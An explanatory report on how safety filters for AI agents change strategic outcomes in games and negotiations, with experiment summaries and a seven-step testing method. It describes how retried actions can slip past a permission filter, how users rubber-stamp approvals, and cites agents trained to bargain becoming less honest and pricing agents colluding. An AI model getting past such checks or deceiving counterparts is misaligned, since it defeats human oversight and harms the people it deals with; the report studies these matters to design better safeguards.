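- If two games have no strictly dominated actions and differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs, the players play them in the same way. Changing the scale means multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

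Sometimes the first assumption is enough. Repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions reduces the original disarmament game to B with R, where both players get 2. After they give up B and R, the game reduces to T with L, where both get 3. Each game has only one remaining outcome, and both players do better in the new one.

The second assumption covers games in which the players might still fail to coordinate. Suppose each action in Bach or Stravinsky has an armed and an unarmed version. If both players are armed, they get the usual payoffs. If neither is armed, each gets 1 more than the usual payoff because it doesn't have to pay for a weapon. If only one is armed, that player gets 5 and the other gets −1. The armed versions strictly dominate the unarmed ones, so both players arm.

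If both give up their armed actions, the remaining game is Bach or Stravinsky with 1 added to every payoff. By the second assumption, players who would have met at Bach still do, and players who would have missed each other still miss. Each player gets exactly 1 more in every case, so we can tell that both gain without predicting which equilibrium they will choose.

The first assumption is the weak point, because dominated actions can affect which equilibrium people and learning agents reach. Suppose the players would coordinate on Bach when the unarmed actions are dominated, but fail to coordinate once only the unarmed actions remain. The row player's payoff then falls from 2 to 1.

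Checking for these improvements can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that testing one proposed disarmament is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, even when there are only two players and one of them gives up a single action. The graph isomorphism problem asks whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, though researchers generally believe it is easier than NP-complete problems. Testing is fast for improvements that need only the first assumption.

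Deciding whether a game has any disarmament of this kind is NP-complete, even in two-player games where only one player gives up actions. If there is a fixed limit on how many actions the players can give up, finding an improvement is no harder than testing one, because there are few enough candidates to test them all.

Promises to give up an action are easier to enforce than some alternatives. Earlier proposals had players give their representatives different goals, which others could confirm only by examining how the representatives made decisions. But anyone who watches the game can see whether a player uses an action it promised to give up. The player could then face legal penalties or damage to its reputation. A mask could enforce the promise directly if the other players could verify the mask.

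### What happened when shielded agents learned together

Chatterji and Acar tested common restrictions, called shields, on learning agents in several games. In their Stag Hunt, two agents each choose Stag or Hare. Each earns 5 if both choose Stag, but an agent that chooses Stag alone is penalized. Without shields, the agents almost always played Hare and earned an average of 1.99 per round. With the strongest shield, they always played Stag and earned 5.00.

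That shield forbids Hare, so each agent can only play Stag, and the experiment doesn't show that the agents learned to cooperate. Another shield steered the agents towards the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each plays Stag 60 per cent of the time. These agents earned about 2.6, while agents without shields never settled on this equilibrium. A shield can therefore keep agents at an equilibrium that they would otherwise move away from as they learn, even if a better one exists.

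In Centipede, a shared pot grows as long as both players continue. A player who stops takes half the pot plus 1 and leaves the other with half the pot minus 1. In the only subgame-perfect outcome, the game ends immediately, because each player would rather stop just before the other does. The table shows the average total return after training in a version with up to 50 rounds.

| Learning method | Without shields | With shields |
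|---|---|---|
| **Policy gradient (PPO)** | 42.83 | 100.50 |
| **Q-learning, occasional random actions** | 34.70 | 100.50 |
| **Q-learning, softmax policy** | 30.10 | 100.50 |

Results without shields varied widely, because some pairs learned to play to the end while others stopped early. Two agents choosing at random both continue only a quarter of the time, so fewer than 1 in 200 of their games reach the fifth round, and they rarely discover how much the later rounds are worth. The shield discouraged stopping early, and the PPO agents with shields played every game to the end from the start of training, so the shield largely determined the result, as it did in the Stag Hunt.

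The agents had more to learn in the spatial version of the Stag Hunt. Two agents moved around a grid and could harvest plants for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one. Hunting alone brought a penalty. A weak shield required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, while a strong one promoted it wherever they were. The first three columns show averages per episode during training, and the last shows the return when Chatterji and Acar evaluated the trained agents.

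| Shield | Plants | Stags | Penalties for hunting alone | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16 |
| **Weak** | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
| **Strong** | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

This is better evidence that a shield can help agents reach a more rewarding way of playing, because the agents still had to find the stag and arrive together. The shields also led to more failed hunts, but the gains from successful hunts outweighed the losses. However, the designers already knew that hunting together was best and built that knowledge into the shields.

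Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some members of a group of five, and the total number of stags rose with each additional shielded agent. Some of that increase must come from the shielded agents, so the total doesn't measure how much the unshielded agents changed. The effect was strongest when all five agents shared the parameters of one neural network. With full sharing, two shielded agents were enough to make the group clearly more cooperative than groups with less sharing.

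When agents share parameters, training a shielded agent directly changes the policies of the unshielded ones, so they may cooperate without a strategic reason to. Results from a public goods game support this explanation. When contributions destroyed value, agents that shared all their parameters still cooperated more than the others, even though this lowered their own rewards. The influence would probably be weaker between agents from different companies, because companies don't normally train shared parameters together.

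### Adoption as a game

If developers can choose whether their agents have a filter, that choice is itself a game. Sometimes one agent's filter is enough to make both agents better off. In the Stag Hunt, if one agent visibly can't play Hare, its partner's best response is Stag, and both earn 5. The first agent gains by adopting the filter whether or not its partner does.

When a developer who filters alone does worse, each developer may prefer that only the others filter. This happens in the road network if the city leaves the link open and each car's owner decides whether to install a filter that keeps the car off it. The table shows trip times, assuming the filtered cars split as evenly as possible between the two original routes.

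| Cars with the filter | Minutes with the filter | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 40 |
| **1** | 45 | 39 |
| **10** | 40 | 30 |
| **12** | 39 | 28 |
| **19** | 35 or 36 | 21 |
| **20** | 35 | – |

The first owner to adopt the filter loses five minutes and saves each of the others one. If all 20 have it, an owner who removes it cuts their car's trip from 35 minutes to 21, so the incentive to remove it is greater when everyone has it than when nobody else does. The only equilibrium is for nobody to adopt the filter, although universal adoption would save every car five minutes.

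The output cap creates the same problem. If only one firm has it, the rival produces more and the capped firm's profit falls from 1,600 to 1,350.

Enforcement can change these incentives. In the road network, an expected penalty worth more than 14 minutes makes using the filter each owner's best choice, whatever the others do. A smaller penalty might lead an owner to adopt the filter when few others have it, but it wouldn't stop that owner from removing it once everyone had it.

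Owners could also make their commitments conditional, for example by having each filter switch on only if all 20 owners sign. An owner who refuses then gets a 40-minute trip instead of a 35-minute one, so signing is a best response if everyone else signs. But a single refusal cancels the arrangement. If the filters instead switch on once 12 owners have signed, the arrangement can survive eight refusals. With exactly 12 signatories, each saves one minute and none wants to withdraw, because withdrawing would bring back the 40-minute trips. The other eight owners each save 12 minutes without restricting their agents, so every owner would rather be one of those eight.

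Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested conditional commitments with learning agents. Each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. Otherwise they all choose freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which unconditional promises by one side don't do. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the agents still have to find the better one.

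Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while agents trained independently without this option defected. In a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents, the agents agreed to more than 99 per cent of joint proposals. To help them find good agreements, the researchers penalised agents during training for proposals that left anyone worse off than playing without commitments. The environment enforced the agreements, so agents couldn't break them. Developers who agree to adopt safety filters would have to enforce the agreement themselves, for example through contracts and audits that confirm the filters are on.

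Conditional commitments can also support restrictions that harm outsiders. The two firms could each agree to cap output at 30 if the other does the same, which would raise both their profits at the buyers' expense. Competition law often forbids such agreements, so competing developers who coordinate on filters may have to show that the filters don't restrict output or raise prices.

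## How can a safety filter be tested for its effect on other agents?

To test whether a filter changes how other agents behave, a developer can run the same agents with and without it, letting the others adapt in each case. The test has to reproduce the filter's details, because two filters that block the same action can create different games.

### How current filters work

Some filters on language-model agents apply fixed rules, while others depend on what the user asked for. The filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, such as deploying software to customers or deleting something the agent didn't create. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action they want, and each approval normally covers one action. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes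 a new policy for each task before the agent starts work.

What triggers a filter affects what other agents can predict. If a fixed rule stops a buyer's agent from cancelling orders, suppliers can learn this once and rely on it. If the user can approve a cancellation, the threat to cancel still exists, but suppliers have to judge what the user will do. If the policy changes with every task, suppliers can learn little from past dealings.

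Filters also differ in what replaces a blocked action. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system that allows a tool call, denies it or asks a person. In the example from OpenAI's guide to human review, an agent that tries to cancel an order pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation, which may happen much later. The supplier might be paid before then, so it has less to fear from a cancellation.

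*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth possibility, changing the action. If a seller's agent offers 85 and its minimum is 90, the filter changes the offer to 90. The buyer sees an ordinary offer and can accept it, whereas a blocked offer would leave it waiting. But a buyer that works out the rule knows the lowest price it can get and can hold out for it.

The other agent may not know that a filter has acted. Claude Code's filter reviews messages to other agents before they are delivered, although by default it allows messages between agents working together in the same session. If it blocks a message and nobody tells the recipient, the recipient can't know whether the filter blocked a message or the sender chose not to send one.

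A filter that allows retries may only delay an action. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tests a filter that removes the first unauthorised call that would change data, sends the agent guidance, and then switches off until the user's next message. If the agent ignored the guidance and repeated the call before that message, the filter would not stop it.

Claude Code allows three attempts before asking a person. If each had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the filter, at least one would succeed about 43 per cent of the time. But the attempts probably aren't independent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, an error it could easily repeat on the next attempt. A test should therefore measure how often an action gets through over a whole negotiation as well as on a single attempt.

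An agent with a mask like the one in *SafeMCP* (2026) can account for the missing action when it plans, but an agent that doesn't know about its output filter may threaten to take an action the filter will block.

### Blocking harmless actions by mistake

A wrongly blocked payment or delivery can look like a defection to the other agent. Suppose two agents cooperate under grim trigger, a strategy in which one apparent defection ends cooperation for good. One agent has a filter that wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of its cooperative actions, the rate Anthropic measured for ordinary tool calls. If that agent acts once per round, cooperation has an even chance of ending by round 173.

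Anthropic's filter reaches that rate by checking actions in two stages. Used alone, the fast first stage would block 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, giving cooperation an even chance of ending by round 8. If the agent can retry before its partner notices, or explain the delay, fewer of the filter's errors will look like defections.

A filter that correctly blocks an action can help the filtered agent even if no other agent changes its behavior. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden tool calls can raise an agent's success rate, because some of those calls would have silently corrupted data the agent needed to finish its task. A test therefore has to separate this direct benefit from any change in how other agents behave.

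### Experiments with and without a filter

Shi and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the one needed here. They used three language models as sellers and had each negotiate with 50 simulated buyers, once with a filter and once without. The buyers followed difficult profiles, such as making extremely low offers or trying to get the seller's bank details. The seller's minimum price was 90, the buyer's maximum was 120, and negotiations lasted at most ten rounds.

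| Seller's model | Filter | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average rounds | Average seller reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | No | 94% | 5.36 | 26.95 |
| **GPT-5.4** | Yes | 96% | 2.58 | 18.39 |
| **Gemini-3.1** | No | 98% | 3.90 | 22.71 |
| **Gemini-3.1** | Yes | 96% | 3.32 | 18.24 |
| **Qwen-3.5** | No | 100% | 2.44 | 19.72 |
| **Qwen-3.5** | Yes | 96% | 2.30 | 21.67 |

The filter blocked every violation the researchers looked for, whereas the GPT-5.4 seller broke a rule in 88 per cent of negotiations without it. The filter's effect on the seller's earnings is less clear. The reward is the amount by which the price exceeds 90, minus 0.1 per round, and a sale below 90 counts as zero instead of a loss. This makes the unfiltered sellers' results look better than they were, so the lower rewards for two of the filtered sellers don't show that the filter weakened their bargaining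 position.

In a separate comparison, the filter's default response to a forbidden offer affected the outcome. When the filter only blocked such offers, 60 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, after an average of 8.54 rounds, compared with 94 per cent after an average of 3.08 rounds when it replaced them with permitted ones. In another test, sellers could try once more after a block, but 34 of the 37 retries also failed.

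These buyers followed their profiles and didn't train against the filter. Shi and colleagues note that a buyer who worked out the minimum price could hold offers at that price, but they didn't test this. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can change how negotiations end, but not whether the equilibria changed. No published experiment on language-model agents seems to combine such a filter with counterparts that learn to respond to it.

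Teo and Bin Tareaf also compared the same models with and without an action, in this case punishment, but they made it available to everyone in a group or to no one. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) switched punishment off partway through a simulation of ten agents sharing a resource, and cooperation then collapsed faster. Those agents followed fixed rules, so the result is little evidence of how language models would respond.

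### What other negotiation experiments add

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models while varying what the agents knew about each other. In one game, two agents traded goods that they valued differently. GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only which goods the other preferred, but 90.8 per cent when they knew each other's exact valuations. With the same change, the share for Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent.

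In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, more information hurt some models much more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only the order of everyone's values and costs, but 64.1 per cent when they knew the exact amounts. Erdogan and colleagues didn't restrict any actions, but their results suggest that telling other agents about a filter could affect different models differently, so a developer should test the filter with the models its agent is likely to meet.

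A test with untrained counterparts could easily miss a filter's effect. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model negotiators accurately worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. Their agreements depended heavily on opening offers. Such an agent might know about a restriction and still fail to exploit it.

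A filter that seems harmless with today's agents could cause harm once their developers train them to bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents trained to bargain became more effective and less honest. When both sides were trained, the deals favoured the seller and the total gains were lower than before training.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents negotiated for both buyers and sellers in a week of sales between the company's employees. The project tested whether stronger models would get better deals, but it didn't test restrictions on the agents' actions.

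### Estimating payoffs by simulation

In most of these settings, nobody knows the payoff table in advance. Empirical game-theoretic analysis builds one from simulations. Researchers choose a few strategies for each agent, run every combination many times and record the average payoffs. They then look for equilibria in the table. A strategy here can be a complete way of behaving, such as a particular model with particular instructions.

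*Game of Phones* (2026) built such a table from conversations between language models playing a phone scammer and an agent that baits scammers. It then calculated the equilibrium and compared it with how the models played. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) used the method to study pricing agents.

The number of strategy combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents with three strategies each have 27 combinations, and six have 729. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which reduces the 729 combinations to 28, as *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) explains. Agents with a filter are not interchangeable with agents without one, so the two groups have to be counted separately. If a filter leaves two of the six agents with only two strategies, those two have 3 combinations and the other four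 have 15, so the table needs 3 × 15 = 45 entries.

Simulated payoffs also contain sampling error. If two actions' payoffs differ by 0.5 on average and the payoff from a single run has a standard deviation of 4, each action needs about 512 runs before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Sampling error can also make two equal payoffs differ slightly, so that a weakly dominated action looks strictly dominated. Masking a weakly dominated action can remove an equilibrium, so a developer should treat such small differences as possible ties.

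The table can't show how agents would use a strategy that isn't in it, so researchers look for new strategies that do better, add them and repeat the analysis. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the method, describes how researchers refine the table as they collect more data.

### A test in seven steps

1. **List the blocked actions and their defaults.** Include the rules for retries and what the other agents see. This can be hard for outsiders. *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that papers on trading agents often mention safety limits but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce.
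2. **Estimate payoffs with and without the filter.** Keep the models, instructions and negotiation format the same. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that structured protocols led to better outcomes than free conversation, so a change of format could hide the filter's effect.
3. **Test each blocked action for dominance.** Do this for single rounds and for plans that cover several rounds.
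4. **Compare the equilibria of the full and restricted games.** If a default adds a new action, include it in the restricted game.
5. **Repeat the comparison with learning agents over long periods.** Don't tell the agents when the last round is. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent began to abandon cooperation one round before the end.
6. **Train a counterpart against each version.** One should learn to do its best against the filtered agent and another against the unfiltered agent. The difference between the filtered and unfiltered agents' payoffs then includes the effect of being exploited.
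7. **Vary how many agents have the filter and who knows about it.** Include cases where the filtered agents know and cases where they don't.

Step 5 matters because records of past behaviour can make a useful threat look unimportant. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), learning agents defected less to avoid punishment, so the punishment was seldom needed. Longer tests could use *BazaarBench* (2026), where language-model buyers and sellers trade repeatedly and a promise made in one trade can affect another.

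The training in step 6 needs to include rounds in which the filter blocks an action. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models in repeated games, penalising illegal moves and discarding rounds in which an agent made a legal move but its opponent didn't. Treating blocked actions the same way would leave out the rounds in which the filter acted. The filtered agent also needs a chance to learn. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained agents that punished greedy partners while pursuing their own goals, so training may make a punishment more valuable than it first appears.

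For step 7, a developer can adapt a table from *CoopEval* (2026), where each player chooses which language model will play for it. If the choice is changed to a filtered or an unfiltered agent, the table shows whether each developer gains by adopting the filter. Testing larger groups also matters because many agents may react the same way at once. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a small price cut makes a large population of shopping agents switch sellers together.

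### An agent that can't cancel a late order

Suppose a buyer's agent orders parts from a supplier, and a filter stops the agent from cancelling an order after the supplier delivers late. The agent then accepts the parts by default. The payoffs are made up, and the buyer's is listed first.

| If the delivery is late, the buyer's agent will | Supplier: On time | Supplier: Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 6, 4 | 2, 6 |
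| **Cancel** | 6, 4 | 1, −2 |

For a single order, a plan to cancel if the supplier is late is weakly dominated, as the price war was in the entry game. The plan doesn't change the buyer's payoff if the supplier delivers on time, and lowers it by 1 if the supplier is late. But the supplier has a reason to deliver on time if it expects late orders to be cancelled. If the agent cancels late orders with probability c, the supplier's expected payoff from being late is 6 − 8c, so it delivers on time when c is more than 1/4.

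The retry rule could therefore decide whether the supplier delivers on time. If 17 per cent of cancellations get past the filter and the agent has one attempt, the supplier earns an average of 4.64 by being late, compared with 4 by being on time. With three independent attempts, 43 per cent would get through, so the supplier would deliver on time.

Now suppose the filter works perfectly and the two agents trade repeatedly. After each order there is a 1 in 10 chance that they stop trading, so they trade ten times on average. The supplier has a third plan, which is to test the buyer by delivering the first order late. If the buyer accepts, the supplier delivers late from then on. If the buyer cancels, the supplier delivers on time from then on. The table shows expected total payoffs.

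| Buyer's plan | Always on time | Always late | Test the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always accept** | 60, 40 | 20, 60 | 20, 60 |
| **Cancel late orders** | 60, 40 | 10, −20 | 55, 34 |

Cancelling is no longer dominated, because it earns the buyer 55 instead of 20 against a supplier that tests it. A dominance test on single orders would have missed this. The full game has two equilibrium outcomes. Either the supplier always delivers on time because the agent would otherwise cancel, or it always delivers late and the agent accepts. With the filter, only the late-delivery outcome remains.

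A short test could still miss the filter's effect. Suppose the supplier starts out delivering on time and tries delivering late on 5 per cent of orders. In 36 per cent of tests with 20 orders, it would never deliver late, so it couldn't discover that the filtered agent can't cancel. A supplier trained to maximise its own payoff would learn to deliver late to the filtered agent and on time to an unfiltered agent that cancels late orders. With the filter, the buyer would then get 20 instead of 60, a strategic cost of 4 per order.

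The loss from the filter also depends on how many buyers have it. If suppliers can't tell which buyers have the filter, and buyers without it always cancel late orders, a supplier gains from delivering a single order late only when more than three quarters of buyers have the filter. Below that share, no buyer loses anything because of the filter. Above it, suppliers deliver late to everyone, and the payoff to buyers without the filter drops from 6 to 1. If suppliers can identify the buyers with the filter, they deliver late only to them.

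### Weighing the cost against the harm prevented

A strategic cost of 4 per order doesn't by itself justify removing the filter, because the filter may prevent larger losses. Suppose that without the filter, the agent would misread delivery dates and cancel 1 in 20 on-time orders by mistake, costing the buyer 100 each time, or an average of 5 per order. The next table uses these made-up numbers to compare the filter with some alternatives, assuming the supplier knows which one is in place.

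| Arrangement | Supplier's best choice | Cost of mistakes | Buyer's net payoff per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter, agent cancels late orders** | On time | 5 | 1 |
| **Filter** | Late | 0 | 2 |
| **Filter and a late fee of 3** | On time | 0 | 6 |
| **A person approves 93% of all cancellations** | On time | 4.65 | 1.35 |
| **A person approves all valid cancellations and stops 80% of mistakes** | On time | 1 | 5 |

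Using the filter here is better than using no filter, despite its strategic drawback. Adding a contract with a late fee is better still, because the supplier then earns only 3 from being late and has no reason to do it. Any fee above 2 would have this effect if the buyer could enforce it reliably.

Human approval can also preserve the threat, but it prevents mistakes only if people check the requests. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. If people approved mistaken cancellations as often as correct ones, suppliers would still deliver on time, but most of the harm would remain.

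*Institutional AI* (2026) tested firms run by language models in a market with no rule against collusion, with a written ban, or with penalties enforced from outside. Developers could add a version with a filter to see whether penalties can prevent the same harm with less strategic disadvantage.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) reports tests of 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions. The option to punish consistently increased contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. A filter that blocks punishment could therefore help some groups and hurt others, even if it reduces cooperation in both.

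A more precise filter may avoid the trade-off. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines a model's judgement of each proposed action with automatic checks of facts recorded in the agent's tools. In the late-delivery case, a filter could check the delivery record and allow a cancellation only if the order was late. If the records are accurate, this would stop the mistaken cancellations and still give the supplier a reason to deliver on time.
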